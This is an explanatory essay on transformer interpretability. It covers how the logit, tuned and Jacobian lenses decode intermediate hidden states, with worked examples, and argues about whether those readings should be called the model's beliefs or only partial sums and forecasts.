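# Whether intermediate-layer predictions of neural networks should be read as the model's beliefs at each stage

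## How a prediction is read from the middle of a network

In research on how neural networks work internally, a *lens* is a fixed procedure that turns an intermediate state of a network into a prediction. Researchers mostly use lenses on language models, which take in a text and assign a probability to every candidate for the next word. A language model processes the text in a series of steps called *layers*, and after each layer it holds long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. A lens converts such a list into scores for words, so a researcher can read a next-word prediction at every layer, not just the last.

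Researchers often describe such a reading as what the model believes at that stage. This suggests that the network forms an opinion early and revises it in later layers. The description could also be a loose way of talking about a calculation that the researcher, not the network, carries out. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing roughly what the network computes and where in that computation the researcher applies the lens.

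### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which read text as *tokens*. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in the early lens experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

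The network first looks up a vector for each token in the text. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position without changing its length. The vector at a given layer and position is called the *hidden state*, written *h*.

Each layer makes two changes. The first is *attention*, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For each position, attention scores how relevant that position and each earlier one are, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Later positions are off limits, since the model has to predict them. The second change comes from a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a vector and adds it, which Barez,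 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write for layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

(leaving out some rescaling inside the layer). The two additions together make up the layer's *update*, *F*. For a network with *L* layers, the last hidden state is then

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

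that is, the vector of the input token plus one update per layer. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. The picture of it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to goes back, according to Barez and colleagues, to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). A vector that layer 3 adds stays in the sum at layer 40 unless some layer in between adds something that cancels it. The updates do depend on one another, though: each is a function of the states before it, so a different vector at layer 3 changes what all the later layers add.

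Three operations turn the last hidden state into a prediction. A final *normalization* shifts and rescales the vector to a standard size. The *unembedding*, a fixed matrix *W*<sub>U</sub>, converts the result into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The *softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

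The network does this at every position, so it predicts the next token after each token of the text. To generate a longer passage, a program picks a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it and runs the network again. At the first layer, the hidden state at each position encodes little more than the identity of the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. By the last layer, it has changed so that the unembedding can use it to predict the next token. Ordinary training scores only the prediction made from the last layer and sets no target for the hidden states in between.

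### Stopping the sum early

The simplest lens, the *logit lens*, takes the three closing operations and applies them ahead of time. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the residual sum. Take the hidden state after layer ℓ and write the model's actual logits as a function of it:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big]$$

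Now set every remaining update to zero. The sum disappears and leaves

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}[h_\ell]$$

Softmax turns these scores into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, called the *decoded prediction* for layer ℓ. At the last layer there are no later updates to drop, so the decoded prediction equals the model's real output. The decoded predictions from the first layer to the last form the *prediction trajectory*.

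In a made-up example with two tokens and no normalization, the input vector and the first ten layers together contribute a score of 4 to "Paris" and 5 to "Rome", and the remaining layers contribute 3 to "Paris" and −1 to "Rome". The logit lens at layer 10 converts the scores of 4 and 5 into probabilities, which gives "Rome" 0.73. The full network's scores are 7 and 4, which gives "Paris" 0.95. A researcher gets the 0.73 by applying the network's output step to the layer-10 state. The network itself never computes that number, because it applies the output step only after the remaining layers have processed the state.

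*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the reading as the model's prediction at a layer "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream". In a normal run, later layers do add more. How much the reading depends on this assumption is a separate problem.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist named the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. GPT-2 uses a matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start, and the transpose of the same matrix to turn vectors back into token scores at the end. The post treats this matrix as a dictionary between vectors and words. The first and last vectors make sense when looked up in it, so nostalgebraist looked up the middle ones too.

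A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had tried much the same thing on BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, they fed each hidden layer directly to BERT's output layer, which reproduced the input sentence. But with GPT-2, which continues a text, the decoded predictions almost never looked like the input, and from the early layers on they often looked like guesses about the next token.

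In the main example, the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, processed part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Very early layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, though some of these phases were missing at some positions. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", which is correct. After "model with 175", an intermediate layer gave "million" and the later layers settled on a comma, but the real text has "billion". So the guesses converge on the model's own output, whether or not it is correct. By the middle layers, the token that the model finally ranked first was often already near the top of the decoded list.

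To compare whole distributions instead of top guesses, nostalgebraist used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a distribution *q* departs from a distribution *p* by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, with *p* supplying the weights:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

If the final output gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1, and a middle layer decodes to 0.5 for each, the divergence of the middle layer from the output is about 0.53 bits. Exchanging the two distributions gives about 0.74 bits. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

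Measured against the final output, GPT-2's intermediate predictions made one big jump at the first layer and then approached the output smoothly. The post at first took this to mean that the network discards the input immediately. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that the plots were incomplete. nostalgebraist then added that describing the results as jumps and steps along a path is misleading because KL divergence is not a distance. It changes when the two distributions are swapped, and the divergences along an indirect route can add up to less than the direct divergence. New plots measured each layer against the input instead and showed a much smaller jump. Many input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, which is low for a next-word guess but well above what one would expect if those tokens had left no trace.

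The same problem shows up in an example about copying. The text first explained that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, and then went on: "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word ranked poorly in the decoded predictions until the very last layers, where it rose to the top. This surprised the author, because the model could copy the repeated phrase from the input. The information must have been somewhere in the network all along, in a form that the lens did not show at that position. In later plots, the token did keep a strikingly high rank through the layers at the position of the first "plasma". The author guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens for later use, but noted that the fragments "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract should then have been preserved too, and they were preserved much less well.

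nostalgebraist drew a modest moral from this kind of case and chose the word "lens" to match: it is one way of extracting information from the activations, which probably hold other information that no list of tokens would reveal.

These early observations were made by eye on a few passages and one family of models, and at least one does not generalize. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two later models, the logit lens's top guess was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. The plain lens extracted no useful information from the GPT-Neo models, as nostalgebraist had already found in 2021.

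### From a reading to a belief

The post also contains the sentence that started the debate about belief. Most earlier work on the inside of transformers had looked at attention, that is, at which words the model draws on when it processes another. The logit lens was meant to show what GPT "believes" after each step of processing, as opposed to "how it updates that belief inside the step". In the notation above, what GPT "believes" concerns the hidden state *h*, and how it updates that belief concerns the update *F*. The post puts quotation marks around "believes" but not around "belief", and later writing has been similarly inconsistent.

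The sentence implies that a network has something like a belief after layer 20 and that layer 21 changes it. The derivation of the lens shows only that there is a vector at layer 20 and that applying the output step to it yields a distribution. This leaves open whether the distribution is a belief the network holds at that depth or only a result that an outsider can compute from its state.

Much of the current literature treats the first answer as settled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, says that the lens lets researchers observe the "evolution of belief" across layers. One of its captions calls the decoded distribution the model's current belief, though possibly a noisy one in early layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, uses the language of decisions instead.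 It describes the reading as the probability that the model would give the word if "forced to decode" at that layer. In the 28-layer model it studies, the probability of the forbidden word stays near zero for the first 22 layers, which the paper describes as the model not yet having "decided".

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) builds the idea into a training method. A model writes a chain of reasoning on a mathematics or coding problem, and a checker scores the final answer. To find out which step earned the score, the method restarts the chain from an intermediate point and compares how the versions turn out. It places the restart just before the step at which the model's "belief" about the answer shifts most. One of the paper's three measures of this shift, under the heading "white-box belief reading", uses the logit lens. At each candidate line break the procedure appends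 a prompt for the final answer, feeds in the answer that the chain eventually gave, and records how much log-probability the decoded prediction at each layer assigns to it:

$$b_t^{(\ell)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P^{(\ell)}(a_i)$$

Here *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> are the tokens of the answer, and *P*<sup>(ℓ)</sup> is the decoded prediction at layer ℓ given the text so far, the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. The list of these numbers over all layers stands for the belief at point *t*, and the Euclidean distance between the lists at two consecutive points is the shift. (The shift therefore runs along the text, while each list runs along the depth of the network.)

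The method seems to work. In tests against sampled estimates of the chance of success at each point, one of the three measures ranked first in each of the eight comparisons. This is evidence that the signals help in choosing where to restart, but it does little to show that the lens reveals the model's beliefs. The signal determines only where to restart, the checker still provides the reward, and a bad reading wastes at most one restart.

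Other texts from the same year urge caution. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calls lenses "observational decoders" that do not by themselves establish causal mechanisms. Barez and colleagues first describe the logit lens as revealing what the model would predict if computation stopped at a layer. They then call it correlational, because the decoded tokens are at most information that can be recovered from the state, which the network may not use. Lincroft and colleagues explain the lens to beginners by asking what the model would choose if it "had to commit to a prediction right now", but they add that a token ranked first at layer 10 may disappear under later updates, and that information the model relies on may never rank high.

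In their demonstration, a model processed a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20 the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at the word "Tower". The experimenters copied that hidden state into the same layer of a second run, on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's completion changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The switch from "France" to "Paris" is unsurprising because the second prompt calls for a city, but the top entry in the lens would have been a poor guide to what the state could make the model output.

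## The state after a step and the change made within it

In the Eiffel Tower demonstration, Lincroft and colleagues read one vector with a lens and then copied it into another run. Both operations give information about what the vector contains and what it can do, but not about how the first twenty layers produced it. nostalgebraist's contrast between belief and update separates these two questions, and each can be made precise for a layer ℓ.

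A reading of the *state* describes what the hidden state contains after layer ℓ. It depends only on that vector, so two runs that produce the same vector get the same reading, even if they computed it differently. The logit lens is a reading of this kind. A reading of the *update* describes what layer ℓ added to the vector, which inputs it used (at this position and earlier ones), and how it computed the addition.

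### Scores add up

Part of the second question has an answer in the same terms as the first. Leave normalization aside for the moment. The unembedding is a matrix, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding up. Since the state after a layer is the state before it plus the update,

$$W_U h_\ell - W_U h_{\ell-1} = W_U F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The change in the logits across a layer therefore equals the unembedding applied to the update. This change has one number per token, positive where the layer raised the token's score and negative where it lowered it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, use this identity for the MLP half of a layer.

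Probabilities behave less simply. If *u*<sub>v</sub> is the change in the score of token *v*, then

$$p_\ell(v) \propto p_{\ell-1}(v)\, e^{u_v}$$

and softmax rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that the vocabulary consists of "tea", "coffee" and "milk", and that the state before some layer decodes to logits of (1, 0, 0). The probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The layer adds (0, 2, 0), which makes the logits (1, 2, 0) and the probabilities 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. "Tea" has lost more than half its probability although the layer wrote nothing about tea. Someone who looked only at the two distributions might well guess that the layer had found something against it.

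Now suppose that the layer contains two components, and that one writes (0, 5, 0) and the other (0, −3, 0). The sum is again (0, 2, 0), so the decoded predictions before and after the layer are the same as in the first version. But the mechanism is different, and an experimenter can detect this by removing a component. Without the second one, "coffee" rises to 0.98. The first version had no opposing component to remove. Because different mechanisms can produce identical trajectories, the trajectory alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

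Such cancellation is common in real networks. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, with weights that depend on the input. Geva and colleagues call the weighted vectors sub-updates. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they collected 1,579 cases in which an MLP moved the model's final output token into first place, where it then stayed. In those layers, the ten largest sub-updates gave that token scores that averaged 1.3 but ranged from −4.9 to 8.5.

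They also tested whether people can make sense of an update in vocabulary form. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and searched for patterns shared by at least four tokens. For example, one vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". With punctuation and function words left out, the students' patterns covered 36.7% of the top tokens for single sub-updates, but only 11.8% for whole MLP updates. For random vectors, the figure was 16%. The algebra therefore ensures that every update has a reading in the vocabulary, but that reading may not mean anything to a person, and for whole MLP updates it mostly doesn't.

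### Taking an update apart

*Direct logit attribution* is the usual tool for finding out what each component contributed, and it applies the identity above to one component at a time. It works for attention because an attention layer consists of several *heads* that run in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of theirs, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Multiplying one head's output by the unembedding gives that head's contribution to every token's score. The literature often credits the method partly to *interpreting GPT*, although the aim of that post was to look at states rather than updates.

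Normalization now has to come back in. Real models divide the last hidden state by a measure of its size, and every component affects that size. The common workaround is to take the divisor from the actual run and hold it fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured what this costs. They compared the attributed contribution of a component *c* with its exact direct effect, which they got by subtracting *c* from the last hidden state and recomputing the logits:

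$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}[h_L] - W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}[h_L - c]$$

Across the heads of the smallest GPT-2, the attributions were off by about 49% of the average size of the true effect. The team then fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of the variable divisor, and the error fell to exactly zero. The additive picture is therefore only a rough approximation in ordinary models. It also misses effects that come from changing the vector's length. A component that writes only in directions the unembedding does not use still makes the vector longer. Normalization then shrinks all the scores and flattens the decoded prediction, even though the component did not directly raise or lower any word's score.

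Attribution shows what a head wrote but not where that information came from, so researchers also look at attention. Elhage and colleagues show that one pair of weight matrices determines which positions a head draws on, and a separate pair determines what it does with the content there.

*Attention analysis* covers the first part, and together with attribution it can come close to giving a reason. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) has an example from a model of Sudoku-type puzzles. One head attends to the digits in a stack, a group of neighbouring columns. When a column already contains a digit, the head lowers that digit's score in every cell of the column and slightly raises it in the stack's other columns. Both changes make sense under the puzzle's rules. A lens applied to the state would have shown only that the digit had become less likely.

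Attention patterns can also mislead, because they don't show what determines them. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with *induction heads*, which continue repeated text. Such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This works only because a head in an earlier layer has already added information about the previous token to each position. The earlier head's attention pattern shows that it always attends to the previous token, but not that the copying depends on it.

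*Circuit analysis* is the attempt to recover such chains in full. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for one small ability of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and the model scores the right name above the other in 99.3% of sentences of this type. The team worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence with unrelated names, let the replacement act along only one route (such as straight to the logits), and measured how much the gap between the two names' scores shrank.

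Three heads near the end of the network, the *name movers*, attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Four slightly earlier heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", using a signal from still earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Two *negative name movers* lower the score of whichever name they attend to. One name mover and one negative name mover are in the same layer, so the case of (0, 5, 0) and (0, −3, 0) occurs in a real model, though with different numbers.

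The full circuit has 26 heads and by itself preserves 87% of the gap between the names, but it is still not a complete account. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers had expected the ability to collapse. Attribution had correctly identified the heads that wrote "Mary" in a normal run, but it would have poorly predicted the effect of removing them.

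A list of what each component wrote also doesn't explain why two components oppose each other. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) confirms from the weights that the negative name movers suppress names and the name movers copy names. But it also finds that all five heads implement many other relations, so a purpose inferred from one task may be too narrow.

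In a small model that continues sequences of vectors, *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) finds heads in the last of three layers whose contributions oppose the output, and hypothesizes that they correct an overshoot by the first layer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes another cause in a four-layer language model: later components erase what an early head wrote, which frees room in the residual stream. Direct logit attribution still counts the early head's erased contribution, and makes the erasing components look as if they opposed the token. Hedging, correction and erasure could therefore all produce the same pair of opposing numbers.

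### When the decoded prediction stays flat

Conversely, a layer can do essential work without changing the decoded prediction. The hidden state in the drinks example could have a fourth number that the unembedding ignores. If one layer sets this number to 1, the scores do not change, and the decoded prediction stays at 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The next layer then adds 2 to "coffee" whenever the fourth number is 1. The trajectory changes only at the second of these layers, although the first supplied the information that determined the outcome.

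Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding in real models mostly use a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free for layers to pass information to one another. In the sequence-continuing model, the middle layer's heads write at right angles to the directions that carry tokens, so attribution barely detects their output.

In the "Mary" circuit, the four heads that steer the name movers matter a great deal, but they act by changing where the name movers attend. Only the name movers and the negative name movers had a large direct effect on the gap between the two names. A lens that tracked "Mary" against "John" would therefore show little effect from the steering heads' own writes, and would place the decision in the layers where the copying takes place. It would show even less of the detection of the repeated name, because that happens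 at a different position, the second "John". There, the lens shows earlier versions of the model's prediction for the word after "John", while the signal is for a word four tokens after that one.

Something like this probably explains the late jump of "plasma" that surprised nostalgebraist. If an induction head copied the word, the information linking "say" to "plasma" would be at the position of the earlier "plasma", and nothing at the last position would need to favour the word until the head copied it there. This is a guess about what GPT-2 did in that passage, but it fits the late jump better than the idea that the model changed its mind at the last moment.

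Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, gives an example of factual recall. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up stored facts about Jordan as soon as it reaches the surname. These include "basketball" and "Chicago", though nothing in the sentence so far calls for either. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", but an attention head retrieves it later, at "of".

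### Variables and algorithms, thoughts and mechanisms

Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reviewed the paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic's invitation. The paper presents the Jacobian lens, which reads a hidden state through the average effect that small changes in it have on present and later outputs. Nanda distinguishes *variable interpretability*, which finds the features a network holds, from *algorithm interpretability*, which finds the circuits that compute with them. He puts the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group, where the logit lens also belongs, and expects the Jacobian lens to reveal little about how the variables come about, beyond what a researcher can infer from viewing and intervening on them.

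The terms come from an analogy with computer programs, explained in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022). A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what *x* and *y* stand for, but *x* and *y* get their meaning from how the rest of the program uses them. If that carries over to networks, the two kinds of reading depend on each other. A researcher cannot be sure that a direction in the hidden state stands for "coffee is likely next" without knowing something about the later layers that use it. The lens leaves out those layers and takes the direction's meaning from the unembedding, which is one of many components that read the residual stream and, at a middle layer, is not the next to do so.

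Reading a network's variables may also reveal something about its algorithm. Nanda and two colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose vocabulary includes single tokens for phrases like "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the lens's readings when the model was given puns, crossword clues and lines of verse without context, and in one poem "song" or "poem" appeared shortly after them. When the team pushed the hidden states away from these tokens, the model more often missed a pun or failed to continue a rhyme. The review calls the results preliminary. If they hold up, the network has variables that stand for a procedure it is about to run.

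The philosopher David Chalmers draws a similar division in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes *thought logging*, a system that records an AI's attitudes, such as its goals and degrees of belief, as they change over time. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. *Mechanism logging* would add the internal mechanisms responsible for each entry, and *reason logging* would link an attitude to the earlier attitudes that support it.

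Nanda's distinction does not exactly match Chalmers's, although a prediction trajectory looks a lot like a thought log with one line per layer, and circuit analysis looks like a mechanism log. A variable in Nanda's sense need not be an attitude. The signal that marks the position of the first "John" is a variable, for example, but few people would call it a belief. Chalmers's mechanism log annotates attitudes, so it has no entries until someone has shown that there are attitudes to annotate. Reason logging, the most demanding kind, has no counterpart in Nanda's pair. The "Mary" circuit is a good record of mechanisms, but turning it into a record of reasons ("Mary, because John is already the giver") would require also counting the intermediate signals as attitudes.

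nostalgebraist's contrast is closer to Chalmers than to Nanda. The thing that gets updated inside the step is "that belief".

### Whether an update needs a belief

In probability theory, to update is to revise a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, in light of evidence. In programming, to update a variable is to overwrite it with a new value. A transformer's arithmetic guarantees updates in the programming sense, but whether it also supports the probabilistic sense is a separate question.

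The change across a layer can be compared to a belief update because its formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, but any two distributions without zeros can be related in this form. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then rescales. In the layer formula, *e*<sup>u<sub>v</sub></sup> takes the place of the probability of the evidence, so people who know both formulas understandably talk about layers as if they weighed evidence. However, if *u*<sub>v</sub> is set to the logarithm of the ratio of one stranger's probabilities for tomorrow's weather to another's, the formula makes the first stranger's guess an "update" of the second's, even though neither has revised anything.

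The word "update" need not imply belief. Geva and colleagues write throughout about updates and sub-updates, and about a distribution that changes from layer to layer, without mentioning belief, and their results would be the same if every "update" were called an "addition". Elhage and colleagues, who prefer to speak of reading and writing, go further. In a comment on the logit lens, they suggest that the residual stream is not the fundamental object to study, since it is only a sum, and that it makes more sense to trace how each of its parts connects to the logits. On this view, a decoded intermediate prediction is a subtotal. Like the subtotal on a shop receipt after ten items, it follows exactly from what has been added so far and is not an opinion about the final total.

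However, this understates the importance of the state. Later layers receive only the sum, so if the two versions of the drinks example have the same whole vector at every position, all the remaining layers do the same thing in both. The network's next steps depend on its current state, not on how it reached that state, and this is one of the things people expect of a belief. For example, two jurors can reach the same verdict by different reasoning and cast the same vote.

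The argument from the role of the state still works even if the state is only a sum, but it supports less than the belief reading needs. The later layers use the whole hidden state, while the lens shows only the part that the unembedding picks up. In the example with the fourth number, two states both decode to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 but lead to different outputs because that number is 0 in one and 1 in the other. If anything in the network functions as a belief there, it is the full vector, including the fourth number that the decoded prediction omits.

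## What "the model would output this here" means

A lens that did read the fourth number in the drinks example would give a different distribution for the same state. A statement like "at layer 20 the model would say Rome" therefore depends on the lens as well as on the state. People usually justify such a statement with a counterfactual, which Barez and colleagues describe as what the model would predict "if computation stopped at that layer". But an ordinary transformer has no procedure for stopping at layer 20, so a researcher has to replace the remaining layers with something. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each use a different replacement.

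### Replacing the later layers with nothing

The logit lens sets all later updates to zero, a choice Belrose and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The later layers may add much the same vector on every input, and the network may have learned to rely on that constant addition. Suppose a middle state gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 0, and the remaining layers add about 2 to "dog" whatever the text is. Replacing their updates with zero gives "cat" at 73%, while replacing them with their average gives "dog" at 73%. Either result could be described as the output when the later layers contribute nothing, because "nothing" can mean no vector at all or no information about this particular text.

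Another option is to keep the last layer and skip only those between it and the layer being read. When the plain lens failed on the GPT-Neo models, nostalgebraist tried this, but according to Belrose and colleagues, it helped only partly.

### When a state is stored in other coordinates

Even with the right average, the logit lens assumes that a middle layer's vectors use the same coordinates as the last layer's. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist points out that this need not be true. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotation would preserve all the information, but the lens would return nonsense.

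Two dimensions and three tokens are enough to show this (ignoring normalization). Let the rows of the unembedding be (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, 0) for C. A final state of (2, 0) then has scores of 2, 0 and −2, which gives A a probability of 87%. Now suppose that a middle layer holds this vector turned by 90 degrees, as (0, 2), and that the next layer turns it back by adding (2, −2). The logit lens at the middle layer computes scores of 0, 2 and 0 and reads B at 79%. The same network gives wrong readings for its other outputs too:

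| Final state | Model's output | Middle state | Logit lens at the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | A, 87% | (0, 2) | B, 79% |
| (0, 2) | B, 79% | (−2, 0) | C, 87% |
| (−2, 0) | C, 87% | (0, −2) | A and C, 47% each |

A second network could store (2, 0) in the middle and leave it alone. The two networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. Yet the logit lens suggests that one of them favoured B and then changed to A, while the other favoured A all along. A lens with a learned map would find the matrix that turns the vector back,

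$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and would read A at 87% in the first network as well.

nostalgebraist gives two reasons why real transformers mostly avoid such rotations. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the coordinates alone takes no effort. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are tendencies, however, and Belrose and colleagues found that the coordinates do drift. They compared how the numbers in the hidden state vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open language model, and the patterns grew less alike the further apart the layers were. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it.

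### The tuned lens as a forecast

The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues deals with both problems by fitting a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell\big]$$

The matrix *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> can rotate, stretch or mix the coordinates, and the vector *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> stands in for whatever the later layers usually add. (A matrix plus a constant vector is an *affine* map.) The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> and *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>, so as to minimize the average divergence of the reading from the model's real output:

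$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell\big)\Big]$$

where *p*<sub>L</sub> is the distribution from the last layer and *q*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the softmax of the tuned lens's scores. The maps start out as the identity, which makes the tuned lens equal to the logit lens, and then go through 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, the tuned lens gave plausible predictions much earlier.

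The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the word that actually came next, so it has no incentive to learn facts about language that the model doesn't know. But it can still learn facts about the model's outputs that the state at hand does not contain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a clear case in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and once the researchers removed *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>, its readings nearly matched those of the logit lens. So in those layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> added the same correction for every text.

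The tuned lens therefore changes the question to what the complete model will output, and its reading is the best affine prediction of that output from one intermediate state. Such a prediction can be correct before the model has computed the output, just as someone can correctly predict what a friend will order before the friend has decided.

### The Jacobian lens as a disposition

With the Jacobian lens, researchers replace the later layers by a summary of how those layers respond to small changes. Take the hidden state at layer ℓ and position *t*, increase one of its numbers slightly, and record how much each number in the final hidden state moves, at the same position or a later one. The table of all these rates of change is the *Jacobian* matrix. It differs from one text to another, so the method averages it over a thousand text samples of 128 tokens, over all starting positions *t*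 and over all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big[J_\ell h_\ell\big]$$

When *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the identity, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In the rotation example, the next layer rotates every vector by the same angle, so its Jacobian is the matrix *A* from above. The Jacobian lens therefore also gives A 87%.

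The paper describes the top tokens as the words that a state is, on average across contexts, "disposed to make the model say". This concerns what such a vector tends to cause, now or later in the text, in contexts mostly unrelated to the current one. That is very different from what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The default version for Sonnet 4.5 also measures the effect at the second-to-last layer rather than the last, which seemed to be specialized in calibrating next-token predictions and sometimes added noise.

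The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can disagree because the tuned lens relies on correlations and the Jacobian lens on effects. Suppose the state at the last position encodes that the text is about France, and a later attention head copies "Paris" from an earlier sentence without using this information. The tuned lens can learn to give "Paris" a higher probability whenever the information is present, since the two tend to occur together. The Jacobian lens gives the information no weight, because changing it would not affect the model's output.

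They can also disagree for a purely mathematical reason. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the averaged Jacobian with the linear map that predicts present and future final states from the middle state with the smallest squared error. This map is similar to the tuned lens, but it is trained to match a vector instead of a distribution. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the two maps are identical, however nonlinear the later layers are. Otherwise they can differ a lot. For example, suppose the state is a single number *h* and the remaining layers compute *h*³, so the slope at *h* is 3*h*². If *h* is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is 3, but the best straight line through the two results has a slope of 1. At *h* = 1, the averaged Jacobian would then predict an output of 3 where the network produces 1. In Qwen3-8B, an open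 model, the team found that the averaged Jacobian's errors were larger the further a layer was from the output.

"On average across contexts" also needs some care, because the average reflects what a vector does in some contexts much more than in others. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one nearby, so they concern the next few words. Others involve a few positions that affect, or draw on, many others. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made it better at revealing correct intermediate concepts.

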